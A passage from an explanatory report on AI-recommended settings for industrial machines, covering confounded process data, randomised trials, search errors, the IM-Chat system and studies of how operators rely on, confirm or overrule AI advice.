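The most direct remedy is to vary the setting deliberately and independently of the conditions. For each batch that needs extra drying, the operator could choose the usual time, then toss a coin to decide whether to add or subtract half an hour. At *z* = 1, the batch dries for either 1.5 hours, with 6.5 per cent scrap, or 2.5 hours, with 5.5 per cent. Over many batches, the longer time gives one percentage point less scrap, which is the true effect of an extra hour's drying. Nobody has to measure wetness, because the coin toss gives both groups a similar mix of wet and dry batches.

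The data scientist has to compare batches by the result of the coin toss, which removes the influence of the operators' response to wetness. Just adding the trial runs to the training data doesn't do this. If wetness varies between batches with a standard deviation of 0.5, a straight line fitted to drying time and scrap in the trial runs still implies that each extra hour adds 0.6 points of scrap, because most of the variation in drying time comes from operators responding to wetness. If the plant does measure wetness, the trial also allows the model to separate the effects of drying time and wetness, because the coin toss changes drying time independently of wetness.

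*Learning Actionable World Models for Industrial Process Control* (2025) uses data from deliberate changes to an injection moulding machine, which forces molten plastic into a mould. The real causes of faults are hard to reproduce in an experiment, so the researchers mimic their effects by changing parameters such as injection speed or holding pressure from a reference setting. Sensors in the mould record the resulting pressure curves. Because the changes were planned, the data avoid the problem of operators reacting to a fault. The model is meant to help technicians find the source of a fault, not to choose settings. It also has to be trained afresh for each production setting, so a plant with many products would have to repeat the training many times.

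Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since eight parameters at two values each give 256 combinations. Engineers can instead use a designed experiment, a planned set of runs that varies several parameters at once so that engineers can separate their effects. A standard 16-run plan can estimate each parameter's main effect, but it can't fully separate the interactions between pairs of parameters from one another. That is a serious limitation on a line as non-linear as REHAU's.

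Randomised controlled trials seem more widely feasible than *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) suggests. The paper calls them infeasible in continuous production and describes causal inference from ordinary records as the only viable option. In the drying example, the trial doesn't raise average scrap, because the gains from longer drying cancel the losses from shorter drying. Moulding machines and batch plants also have natural units to randomise. The objection is stronger on a line where material from one setting mixes with material from the next, or where quality results take hours, since each trial then uses up a lot of production.

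A causal model can make better use of ordinary records if engineers know enough about the process. They draw a diagram of which quantities affect which others, and this determines what the model holds constant. In the drying example, arrows would run from wetness to both drying time and scrap, and from drying time to scrap, so the data scientist would compare batches of equal wetness. If nobody measured wetness, or drying time never varied at a given wetness, the diagram would show what data were missing.

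*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) tested the idea on simulated production batches. On ordinary test data, most of the models predicted energy use with a total error below 13 per cent of total consumption, and the causal models as a group did no better than the purely predictive ones. The researchers then set the batch size to 300 in the simulation and left the other variables as they were in the training data. All the models became less accurate, but every causal model now beat every purely predictive one. Even a causal model built on simple linear regression did better than the best predictive model, a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

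This is good evidence that a test on past data can fail to distinguish a model that can choose good settings from one that can't. It is weaker evidence that causal models will work in a factory, because the researchers specified how the simulated factors affected each other. A plant's engineers have to work out the causal diagram themselves and may leave out a factor like wetness.

### Why the best-looking setting disappoints

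A search can mislead even if the training data come from a perfect experiment. Suppose 100 candidate settings would all give 6 per cent scrap, and the model's prediction for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The model looks unbiased in a test, but the search picks the candidate with the lowest predicted scrap, which is the one whose scrap the model underestimates most.

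If 100 candidate settings would all produce 6 per cent scrap, and the model's prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the most favourable error would average about 2.5 standard deviations, or 1.25 points. The screen would then show about 4.75 per cent scrap for the best-looking setting, but the machine would produce 6. With 1,000 candidates, the average would rise to about 3.2 standard deviations. Similar settings usually have similar errors, so a real search understates scrap by less than a search of the same number of independent candidates, though it still tends to understate it.

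In this example the predicted scrap rate is too low, but the product is no worse because all the candidates are equally good. The search does harm when the model is less accurate for some settings than for others. Suppose 50 familiar settings would give 5 per cent scrap, with prediction errors of 0.2 percentage points, and 50 unfamiliar ones would give 7 per cent, with errors of 1.5 points. The lowest predicted scrap rate will be about 4.6 per cent among the familiar settings and about 3.6 per cent among the unfamiliar ones. The search will therefore usually choose an unfamiliar setting, and the plant will get 7 per cent scrap.

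An uncertainty bound can prevent this. The software adds two standard deviations to each setting's predicted scrap and ranks the settings by the total. The most promising familiar setting then scores about 5.0 and the unfamiliar one about 6.6, so the software recommends the familiar one. The plant may miss some real improvements, but it should have fewer bad surprises.

The bound is only as reliable as the error estimate used to calculate it. SupRB measures each rule's error on the same runs it used to fit the rule, which tends to underestimate the error on new runs. Heider and colleagues did this in 2020 because factories have few labelled examples, but acknowledged that separate data would help. A plant could hold back some runs to estimate the errors, and check the chosen setting with a second model trained on different runs.

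However, uncertainty bounds can't correct for operators' habits. In the drying example, the wrong formula fits every past batch exactly, so a bound based on past errors would have zero width. The bound has to apply to the effect of changing the setting. *A Survey on Federated Causal Discovery and Inference* describes xFBCI, a method that uses data from several sites to estimate causal effects as probability distributions. Researchers have applied it to electrohydrodynamic printing, which uses an electric field to draw out ink.

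### Settings outside past experience

A search can also pick bad settings when it goes beyond the range of past data. For 3D printing, Heider and colleagues describe quality that improves as the plastic gets hotter, until it becomes too soft to keep its shape. Suppose a plant has records only from 200 to 210 °C, where a quality score rises from 70 to 80. A straight line through these points predicts a score of 100 at 230 °C. If the operating limits allow 230 °C, the search will choose it, and the printed part may sag.

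Lee, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Knowledge-Guided AI for Inverse Design in Manufacturing*, consider this problem common in manufacturing. Plants mostly collect data within their established operating ranges, because experiments elsewhere are expensive, so models fit well inside those ranges and fail outside them. The researchers illustrate this with a mathematical test function of two variables. When the model was trained on an evenly spaced grid of points, the search found the best setting. When the same number of points were placed at random or bunched in one area, the models also fitted their data closely, but the search could get stuck on a worse setting.

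Checking each parameter separately can miss untried combinations. An extruder's past runs might include high speeds and cool zones, but never both in the same run. A SupRB rule has one range for speed and one for temperature, so a rule that covers both kinds of run also covers the untried combination, even though its error estimate comes entirely from other runs. Training can make this worse because it rewards rules for covering wider ranges. In the 2020 version, the "if" part of a rule described only the conditions, so a matching rule didn't show whether anyone had tried the proposed settings.

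Engineers can keep the search for settings closer to what is known. Lee and colleagues recommend that experts build practical limits into the problem from the start and remove parameters that have little effect, but warn that a parameter that seems unimportant in the available data may matter under other conditions. They also suggest models that obey known physical equations. These models can generalise better from few data, but engineers only partly know the equations for many manufacturing processes.

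#### Exploring in small steps

To find better settings outside its past range, a plant has to try some. Bayesian optimisation is a way to do this with few trials. A model predicts the result of each possible setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The software picks a setting that looks promising or would be informative, someone tries it, and the result is used to update the model before the next pick.

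A version with safety constraints tries a setting only if even a pessimistic prediction stays within a limit. Suppose the melt pressure must stay below 250 bar and predictions have a standard deviation of 10 bar. With a margin of two standard deviations, the software may try a setting with a predicted pressure of 220 bar, where the pessimistic value is 240, but not one with a prediction of 235, where it is 255. More settings become available as new results reduce the uncertainty. The method depends on a realistic estimate of uncertainty and a starting point known to be safe.

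*When AI Bends Metal* (Tarraf, Kassem-Manthey and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayesian optimisation to deep drawing, in which a punch presses a flat metal sheet into a die. A deep-learning model trained on past runs first estimates five parameters, including the thickness of the sheet and the pressure that holds its edge. The estimate can fall outside acceptable ranges when the part's shape or material is new. A simulation then predicts how the part would turn out, as percentages across seven categories from insufficient stretching through safe to cracked. The optimisation uses these results to choose the next parameters to simulate, until it reaches a limit such as a maximum number of rounds or an energy budget. An expert can guide the search instead, and may check the final design before production.

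This design avoids the problem of operators' habits because the software sets the parameters in the simulation. It also catches settings that look good only by chance, because the software tests them in the simulation. But a simulated crack wastes only computing time, so the study doesn't test whether software could safely search for settings on a real press. The simulation may also be wrong in important ways, as in the Darmstadt energy experiment.

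#### Declining to advise

A model can also withhold a recommendation when it has too little relevant data. One interviewee at REHAU thought operators could do without success probabilities and measures of rule quality as long as the model's proposals weren't guesses. The software could check how many past runs used similar settings in similar conditions, and show no proposal if there were too few. Learning classifier systems make this check easier to inspect because they can list the past runs behind each rule. Even a long list of similar runs may be out of date after drift, when the material, machine or sensors have changed.

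A model that declines to recommend settings in unusual situations leaves inexperienced operators without help when they most need it. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* suggests filling these gaps with rules from REHAU's existing troubleshooting tool. Engineers can also use the model's weak areas to decide where to collect new data.

### What the evaluation of IM-Chat tested

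*IM-Chat* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets injection-moulding workers ask for settings in their own language. A large language model interprets the question and selects from several tools. It can search a troubleshooting table, a 227-page machine manual or the internet, or call a separate model that generates settings.

That generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and turns it step by step into something resembling its training data, in this case production records. It takes the temperature and humidity of the factory and of the machine as input, and produces 64 candidate sets of ten settings: three injection speeds, three pressures, three positions and a hold time. Another model estimates each candidate's chance of giving a good part, and IM-Chat recommends the one with the highest estimate, which is level 2 with a single suggestion.

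Each of the problems above could affect this design. Picking the highest of 64 estimates favours candidates that the second model overrates. The moisture of the plastic isn't among the four readings, so if operators adjusted the settings for it, the records could mislead the generator as they did in the drying example. IM-Chat asks the worker for any of the four readings that are missing, which is a useful way of declining to advise, but this doesn't establish whether the readings resemble the training data. The researchers also instruct the module that plans each answer to treat information from the tools as accurate and needing no review.

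Experts scored IM-Chat's answers from 0 to 10 for relevance and correctness. One hundred questions needed one tool or ordinary reasoning, including 25 that needed the settings generator, and another 60 combined the generator with another source. The researchers compared three OpenAI models, all now old. GPT-4o did best on the combined questions, averaging 9.2 when the other source was the troubleshooting table, 7 when it was the manual and 5.4 when it was the internet. GPT-3.5-turbo often failed to call the generator.

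Lee and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the answers to test whether a language model could replace the experts. On the questions that needed one tool, its scores for the GPT-4o version were almost unrelated to the experts' scores (correlation −0.14). On the combined questions, it gave the highest scores to GPT-3.5-turbo, which the experts had rated far below GPT-4o. The researchers concluded that expert judgement was still necessary.

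The evaluation therefore tested whether IM-Chat understood questions, used the right tools and gave answers that experts considered correct. It didn't run the recommended settings on a machine, and the researchers refer to separate validation experiments on the generator for that. A newer language model would probably choose tools more reliably, but it wouldn't improve the settings, because the generator produces them.

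A smaller check shows why this matters. The researchers asked for settings in four languages, giving the same four readings each time. Six of the ten settings were practically identical in all the answers, but the other four differed:

| Language | Injection speed 1 | Injection pressure 2 | Injection pressure 3 | Hold time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20 | 140 | 130 | 0 |
| Korean | 38 | 120 | 130 | 0.9 |
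| Thai | 20 | 120 | 150 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 20 | 120 | 150 | 0 |

Lee and colleagues described the results as consistent across languages. The differences may be due to chance rather than language, because a diffusion model starts from random noise and can give a different answer each time. All of these settings might also make good parts, because more than one setting often works. But a Korean-speaking operator would have started the injection almost twice as fast as a colleague who asked in English. An expert could not tell from the answers alone which machine would make better parts, so the plant would have to mould some parts at each setting and measure them.

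## Do operators rely on AI advice when they should?

A model that chooses good settings improves the product only if operators follow its advice, but they also need to ignore the advice when it is wrong. Their trust is warranted if they rely on a system as much as its reliability justifies. On the extruder, an operator with warranted trust would readily follow the model for a familiar product but be wary of it with a new granulate. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice.

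A plant can't tell from the acceptance rate alone whether operators' trust in a model is warranted. Suppose the model makes 100 proposals, of which 90 would improve the product and 10 would make it worse. One operator refuses the 10 bad ones. Another refuses 10 at random, on average nine good ones and one bad one. Both accept 90 per cent, but only the first operator's trust is warranted. To tell them apart, the plant needs to know what share of the good proposals each operator accepts and what share of the bad ones each refuses.

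People may also reject advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers judged images with the help of AI recommendations. Some followed the AI less because they worried about how they would be seen at work. The effect was equivalent to randomly overruling 14 per cent of the recommendations that the other workers accepted. The task was not factory work, but an operator known for 20 years of experience might also not want to be seen taking a computer's advice.

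### What REHAU's staff expected operators to want

Before designing the model for REHAU's extruder, Heider and his co-authors asked people at the company what explanations it should give. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* reports a pilot interview with the director of the smart factory department and four main interviews, of about 45 minutes each, with a process engineer who supervises edge-band production, a manager from the window branch, the head of the data lab and a member of the lab's staff. The engineer and the manager had started as operators, but none of the four was a current operator, so the interviews provide only second-hand evidence of what operators want.

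The interviewees expected different roles to need different explanations:

| Role | Explanation | How much of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Two or three sentences, on request; perhaps pictures of likely faults; no graphs or formulas | At most about four rules that match the situation |
| Team leader | Text, with graphs where useful | The same few matching rules |
| Process engineer | Detailed tools, especially for decisions that went wrong | The whole model, with at most 15 to 20 rules for extrusion |
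| Data scientist | Statistics and formulas | Mainly the matching rules; 30 to 100 in total would be very complex to analyse |
| Production manager | Dashboards of overall performance and the causes of errors | Little interest in single decisions |

An explanation for an operator might read: "Raise the screw speed to 52. The pressure should settle near 156 bar. In similar runs, speed had the largest effect." A process engineer would want to see the rules behind the 156 bar prediction and check whether they make sense for the material.

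The director thought experienced operators would probably disregard the agent and solve problems themselves. The main interviewees were less sure: they agreed that experienced people would find some predictions too obvious to need explaining, but three of them thought very experienced staff might want more detail when the model detected something the staff had missed. The two former operators said that whether someone asked for an explanation depended more on attitude and motivation than on experience. The window-branch manager expected newcomers to welcome the system because they could consult it without disturbing a colleague.

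An experienced operator who ignores the agent isn't necessarily relying on it too little. If the operator's own settings are just as good, the plant loses nothing. The plant does lose when the model has picked up a pattern that the operator has missed, and an operator who never looks at the proposals won't find out.

The director also expected that as the agent became more autonomous, operators would ask for fewer explanations and process engineers would ask for more. When something went wrong, the operator would know less about what the agent had set and why, so the engineer would have to get that information from the model. At level 4, the operator at the machine might therefore understand its settings least, as well as losing practice in choosing them.

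The interviewees disagreed about how much accuracy to give up for a model people can understand. The process engineer thought operators would prefer a transparent model as long as it performed about as well as an opaque one. The data lab's staff would replace a substantially worse transparent model with an opaque one that had passed rigorous statistical tests. Operators at the two plants also seemed to differ in how often they would want explanations. Those making edge bands were expected to ask often, while those making window profiles, who sometimes run several lines at once, would ask mainly when something had gone wrong.

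These interviews are useful for designing a screen, but they can't show whether explanations would help operators make the right decision. The process engineer said operators would trust the predictions more if they knew which lines and products the data came from and who had built the model. That information could increase trust in bad proposals as well as good ones. The window-branch manager thought operators would simply follow the suggestions as long as the predictions were correct. If so, they would be poorly prepared for the first bad proposal after a long run of good advice.

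### Heatmaps at a Siemens factory

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an explanation helped factory workers to follow an AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. The experiment took place in the summer of 2021 with the workforce of one shift at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The final sample was 48 workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience. It excluded six people who ran out of time and two who approved every product.

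Each worker looked at 200 images of circuit boards and approved or rejected each board. Twenty-eight of the boards had defects, such as a missing or wrong component. The workers had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per image, and could compare each board with a picture of a faultless one. They also saw an AI model's score for each board, from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often.

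Workers randomly assigned to the second group saw the same scores, plus a heatmap that coloured the parts of the board that the AI flagged as possibly defective.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faultless boards a worker approved and the share of defective boards the worker rejected. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
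|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI would have done alone. Most of their errors came from overruling the AI when it was right. The AI's published accuracy implies that it missed two defects and raised three false alarms in the 200 images. On average, a worker without heatmaps overruled about 13 of the 195 correct predictions and accepted fewer than one of the five wrong ones. A worker with heatmaps overruled about three correct predictions on average.

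Workers took about five seconds per image with or without heatmaps, and most of those who had heatmaps did slightly better than the AI alone. But the finding that heatmaps helped workers catch the AI's mistakes is based on five images, which were the same for everyone, so different mistakes might have given a different result. The experiment also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the score alone made inspection better or worse.

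Senoner and colleagues argue that explanations help by letting experts check the AI's reasoning against their own knowledge. But in their follow-up test, heatmaps improved performance by 6.3 percentage points among people recruited online who had no factory experience, not much less than the 7.7 points among the Siemens workers. This suggests that heatmaps help simply by showing people where to look, since someone who has never worked in electronics can still notice that a component is missing.

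### Radiologists with the same kind of help

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2024 with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps again improved balanced accuracy, from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent. Radiologists with heatmaps followed 82.1 per cent of the AI's correct predictions, compared with 72.4 per cent for those who saw only the score. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of its wrong predictions, 50.8 per cent compared with 57.7 per cent.

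The heatmaps therefore seem to have made the radiologists agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. This still improved their overall results because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 images. On average, radiologists with heatmaps each followed about 4.4 more correct predictions and 0.35 more wrong ones than those without. The paper's conclusion that explanations helped experts overrule wrong predictions holds for the factory workers but not for the radiologists. The AI again made only five mistakes, so the drop in the share of wrong predictions the radiologists overruled, from 57.7 to 50.8 per cent, could be due to chance.

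In a factory, whether heatmaps help would depend on what each kind of error costs. With the radiologists' figures, they would do more harm than good if accepting a wrong prediction cost more than about 13 times as much as rejecting a correct one. The ratio may well be below 13 on an edge-band line but far above it on a chemical reactor.

### Suggested controller values in a simulated plant

Neither group of experts was choosing settings. Participants in an experiment with a simulated formaldehyde plant came closer, because the AI gave them values to enter into a controller. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested 47 graduate students of chemical engineering in two groups, though the stated group sizes of 23 and 25 add up to 48. Both groups had the plant's procedures on screen, and one group also had suggestions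 from the AI.

Each participant worked through three faults, lasting 15 to 18 minutes each:

- The automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
- A cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor. The participant had to control the temperature while a field operator made the repair, with many alarms going off.

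The suggestion box showed the likely cause of the fault, sometimes before any alarm, and a shortened procedure with the value to enter. Participants who agreed pressed a button to acknowledge the suggestion and then made the change themselves, which is level 2. An earlier version of the paper, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), explains how the value was chosen. A probabilistic model built from expert knowledge identified the fault and gave a range for the setting, and a reinforcement learner then calculated an exact value. If that value fell outside the range, the screen showed only the range, which usefully warns operators that the advice is less certain.

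The group with AI reacted sooner, brought the plant back to normal faster, entered values closer to the procedures and reported a lower workload. The consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. The AI group's situation awareness was lower, although the paper's abstract and conclusion describe it as higher. Abbas and colleagues chart these differences as averages without giving the statistical significance of each, so the smaller ones may be due to chance.

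When many alarms went off at once, participants with AI entered less accurate values and found the task harder. The AI's suggested setting for reactor cooling kept changing, and participants had to keep up with it by hand while dealing with the alarms. The researchers propose either letting the system act by itself in such cases or leaving the whole task to the operator. The first option is consistent with the argument for automatic adjustment, but the experiment didn't test it with a person supervising.

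The experiment provides little evidence about overreliance because the researchers designed the scenarios so that the AI's suggestions were close to optimal. A participant who followed every suggestion without thinking would have done well, and no one had to spot a bad suggestion. The researchers warn of overreliance, and the lower situation awareness is a reason to worry about how such a participant would respond to a bad suggestion.

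Some of the results do bear on underreliance. Among six participants in the AI group who were compared in detail, the one who knew the industry best relied on the written procedures, while the one who knew it least relied on the AI. That fits the REHAU director's expectation, but across all participants, those more familiar with control rooms used the AI's suggestions more and found them more helpful. The effect of experience on reliance may therefore depend on the kind of experience.

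The participant who relied on the procedures failed to control the plant, yet gave the AI a higher trust score than the participant who had followed it. The researchers think this person may have realised afterwards that the AI's advice would have worked. Because operators can report trusting an AI whose advice they didn't use, a plant that wants to know whether they rely on a model has to look at what they do.

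Simpler changes can also help operators. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared four levels of support on the same simulator, with 92 participants in all. In the reactor scenario, fewer participants let the temperature reach the highest alarm when software filtered out less important alarms. In the two easier scenarios, the filter made no significant difference to errors. A plant whose operators can't keep up could try better alarms before or alongside an AI that suggests settings.

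### Why a proposed setting is harder to judge

The Siemens result may not carry over to machine settings. When a heatmap highlighted a corner of a circuit board, the worker could look there and see whether a component was missing. An operator who gets a proposal to raise the screw speed can only judge whether it makes sense, because the strip that the new speed would produce doesn't exist yet.

An explanation helps with that question if the model's mistake conflicts with something the operator knows. In the drying example, most operators would reject an explanation that shorter drying times go with less scrap. But a wrong explanation involving eight parameters can sound reasonable and may make the operator more confident in a bad proposal. The radiologists probably faced a similar problem, since a shadow on an X-ray is harder to judge than a missing component.

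It is also harder to find out afterwards whether the operator or the AI was right about a machine setting. A circuit board is defective or not whatever the inspector decides, so someone can test it later. But an operator who accepts or refuses a proposed setting sees only the result of the setting used, not what the alternative would have done, and a change in the material may have affected that result too. Several settings may also be good enough, so a proposal that differs from the operator's own choice isn't necessarily wrong.

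Operators have one advantage over the inspectors, because they often know things the model has no data on, such as how wet the granulate is. An explanation could help them use that knowledge by listing the conditions the model took into account. An operator who saw that wetness wasn't on the list would know to be careful with the model's advice on a wet batch. REHAU's staff recommended short explanations that emphasise the three or four most influential parameters, and these might not include the full list.

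### How operators learn when to trust a model

Operators can also learn how reliable a model is by testing it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives the example of a plant operator who receives a warning that a pump needs replacing. She keeps a spare ready and ignores the warning to see whether the pump fails. She could also check whether the system would still have caught the past failures it predicted if its warning threshold had been higher.

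An operator learns more about a model by accepting its advice on machine settings than by ignoring it, provided that the screen also shows a prediction. If the model predicts 156 bar after a change and the pressure settles at 157, the operator has some evidence that the model works for this product. If the pressure repeatedly settles at 165, the operator has a reason to be wary, even if the product is still acceptable. This check works on an extruder, but much less well in a paper mill that has to wait for laboratory results.

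Even with quick results, operators may not see a serious mistake for a long time. If one proposal in 50 contains such a mistake and an operator sees five proposals per shift, the operator will see one about every ten shifts. Assuming the mistakes are independent, more than a third of operators would see none in their first ten shifts. They would have good reason to think the model was reliable, but no experience of recognizing its serious mistakes.

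Too many false or unimportant warnings cause the opposite problem. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes software that predicts maintenance needs in the chassis division of a German car manufacturer. The software issued a warning whenever readings crossed certain thresholds. The warnings burdened the operators and risked eroding their trust in the system, so the operators often pooled the warnings and decided for themselves which were urgent. This can be a sensible response to an unreliable system, but operators who get used to discounting warnings may also discount a correct one. The case study draws on company documents and four interviews, only one of them with a plant operator, and it concerns maintenance rather than machine settings.

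There is still little evidence from factories about how operators respond to recommended settings. At Yokkaichi, operators spent six months deciding which of the AI's valve settings to enter. This was a good opportunity to measure whether they trusted the AI when they should, but the companies' accounts don't include a refusal rate. At Dow, only specialists tried the AI adviser. AspenTech says each of its recommendations can be traced to a simulation, but Brian Ashcraft of Dow told Chemical Processing that he "can't visualize the relationship" behind the advice. He also said that experienced engineers can often reach the same conclusions faster without an AI agent.

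*Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) found a similar gap in research on manufacturing that puts workers' needs first. It cites earlier reviews which found that researchers in this field pay too little attention to workers' trust and autonomy, and that they propose frameworks faster than they test them in practice. Its own survey covers 39 papers, mostly about fatigue, workload and scheduling, so it could easily have missed a study of operators and machine settings.

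A plant can collect some of the missing evidence itself. Operators could write down the setting they would choose before they see the model's proposal, which would also keep them in practice. The plant could then record whether they changed their minds and what quality resulted. Process engineers could review the cases where the operator and the model initially disagreed, because when both choose the same setting, the plant can't tell whether the operator relied on the model. The plant still wouldn't know what quality the other setting would have produced, but on a line that makes many similar batches, it could try each setting on some of them.

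## Does operator confirmation stop bad settings?

At level 3, operators express their trust in the model by pressing a button to accept its proposal. The log looks the same whether they studied the proposal or pressed the button out of habit. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a paper on safety-critical work, warns that a record of human acceptance does not by itself establish that the result is correct.

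### When nobody answers

How a plant sets up confirmation matters most when the operator doesn't respond. For example, the model might propose raising the extruder's screw speed from 48 to 52 revolutions per minute while the operator is busy at another machine.

If the plant requires approval, the speed stays at 48 until the operator confirms the change. This is level 3 in the strict sense. If nobody answers, the line keeps running at the old setting. That is harmless when the pressure is steady, but not when the pressure is drifting out of range and the proposed change would have corrected it. Proposals also go out of date. An operator who comes back after 40 minutes and confirms one may be correcting a problem that no longer exists, so every proposal needs an expiry time.

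If the plant uses a veto, the system raises the speed after, say, two minutes unless the operator objects. The system counts silence as consent, and it can't distinguish an operator who agreed from one who never saw the screen. When the operator is away, the veto works like level 4 with a two-minute delay.

A system can also raise the speed at once and then ask whether to keep it. The plant must decide in advance what happens if the operator doesn't respond. The new speed could stay, as at level 4, or the system could restore the old one, as a computer does when nobody confirms a new screen resolution. Confirming afterwards helps on an extruder because the operator can judge the measured pressure instead of a prediction. But it suits only settings that take effect quickly and do little harm in the meantime, since going back to 48 doesn't repair the strip already made.

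### Two harmful proposals in a shift

In a hypothetical eight-hour shift, the model makes 200 proposals, 2 of which would do harm. The operator stops 80 per cent of the harmful proposals and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the good ones.

On average, the operator stops 1.6 harmful settings and lets 0.4 through. The operator also rejects 5 per cent of the 198 good proposals, or about 10. That makes 11.5 rejections, of which only 1.6, or 14 per cent, were warranted. In general,

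share of rejections that were warranted = *hs* / (*hs* + (1 − *h*)*r*)

Here *h* is the share of proposals that are harmful, *s* is the share of harmful proposals the operator rejects, and *r* is the share of good proposals the operator rejects. Because harmful proposals are so rare, about six in seven of the proposals that even a careful operator rejects are good.

The plant gives up 9.9 good settings to avoid 1.6 harmful ones, so these refusals are still worthwhile if a harmful setting loses the plant more than about six times what a good one gains. The plant also has to count the operator's time, since reviewing 200 proposals at 30 seconds each takes an hour and 40 minutes of the shift.

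If attention falls, the operator may start accepting nearly everything, or may go on refusing as often as before but with less thought:

| | Attentive | Accepts nearly everything | Refuses with less thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals stopped | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Good proposals rejected | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Harmful settings that pass | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Good settings lost | 9.9 | 2.0 | 9.9 |
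| Rejections that were warranted | 14% | 23% | 6% |

The operator who accepts nearly everything lets through three and a half times as many harmful settings as the attentive one, but a larger share of this operator's refusals are right. A manager who judged operators by that share would wrongly prefer the one who accepts nearly everything. Production also runs more smoothly under this operator, who rejects only two good settings, while the attentive operator rejects ten.

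Absence has a different effect. Suppose the operator doesn't respond to 30 per cent of the proposals but is fully attentive to the rest. If the plant requires approval, only about 0.3 harmful settings pass, but the plant loses about 66 good ones, mostly because they expire. If settings instead take effect unless the operator vetoes them, the plant loses about 7 good ones, but about 0.9 harmful ones pass. Requiring approval is then better only if one harmful setting costs more than 99 missed improvements. That may be true of a chemical reactor, but probably not of an edge-band line where a bad setting means a few minutes of scrap.

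The 80 per cent figure is probably too high, because operating limits already block the proposals an operator would most easily recognise as wrong, and the harmful ones that remain look ordinary.

Confirmation also becomes harder to justify as the model improves. If only one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, the attentive operator sees one every five shifts, and fewer than 2 per cent of refusals are warranted. To justify confirmation, a harmful setting would then have to lose about 62 times what a good one gains. Few people could stay attentive when harmful proposals are so rare.

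### Why attention falls

When people supervise a system that is usually right, they may check it less than its reliability warrants, which researchers call automation complacency. They may also show automation bias, which means relying too heavily on the system's output and discounting evidence against it.

Automation bias causes errors of commission, in which an operator acts on wrong advice, such as by confirming a harmful screw speed. It also causes errors of omission, in which an operator overlooks a problem that the system did not flag, such as falling pressure. A confirmation button can only help with errors of commission, and operators who get used to waiting for prompts may make more errors of omission.

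Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Operators who run several lines normally work under these conditions. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, the review found complacency and bias in experts as well as novices, and training alone did not prevent the errors.

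The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias persists with AI tools and seems to vary in size with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. In one experiment described in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), people relied more and more on wrong advice as they went through a series of finished recommendations. The researchers had expected this in long, tiring sessions. A factory shift is longer than a laboratory session, so a fall in attention like the one in the table is plausible, although nobody has measured its size for machine settings.

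Expertise helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not reliably. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and people recruited online, who made decisions about tutoring while seeing an AI's label. When the label was wrong, the tutors answered incorrectly 66 per cent of the time and the online participants 75.5 per cent. Some would have been wrong without the AI, but a control group that saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions.

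How well people check AI suggestions also depends on their attitude to AI. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who were sceptical of AI found its errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation relied on it too much. This result suggests that the operators keenest on the model would be the weakest check on its settings, though a plant might naturally choose them for the job.

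Reviewers sometimes catch most of an AI's mistakes, as people checking court cases with an AI assistant did in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). They gained more accuracy by following its correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones. But someone reviewing a court case can look up the answer in the documents, which an operator judging a proposed setting can't do.

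Direct evidence from industry is scarce. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a dashboard with a chatbot as support for industrial tasks, but does not measure whether people accept individual AI recommendations. In Amazu and colleagues' simulated control room, only 23 people had AI support, and the participants were mostly master's students, with an average age of 25.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* lists three ways in which researchers define excessive reliance. By one definition, people rely too much if they accept a larger share of proposals than the share that is correct. In the shift of 200 proposals, the operator who accepts nearly everything passes this test despite missing 70 per cent of the harmful proposals, because the operator accepts 98.7 per cent of all proposals and 99 per cent are good. The same operator also passes under the second definition, by which people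 rely too much if they accept wrong proposals more often than right ones. The third definition also considers what the person would have decided without help. It is the most informative, but a plant can use it only if operators record their own choice before seeing the proposal.

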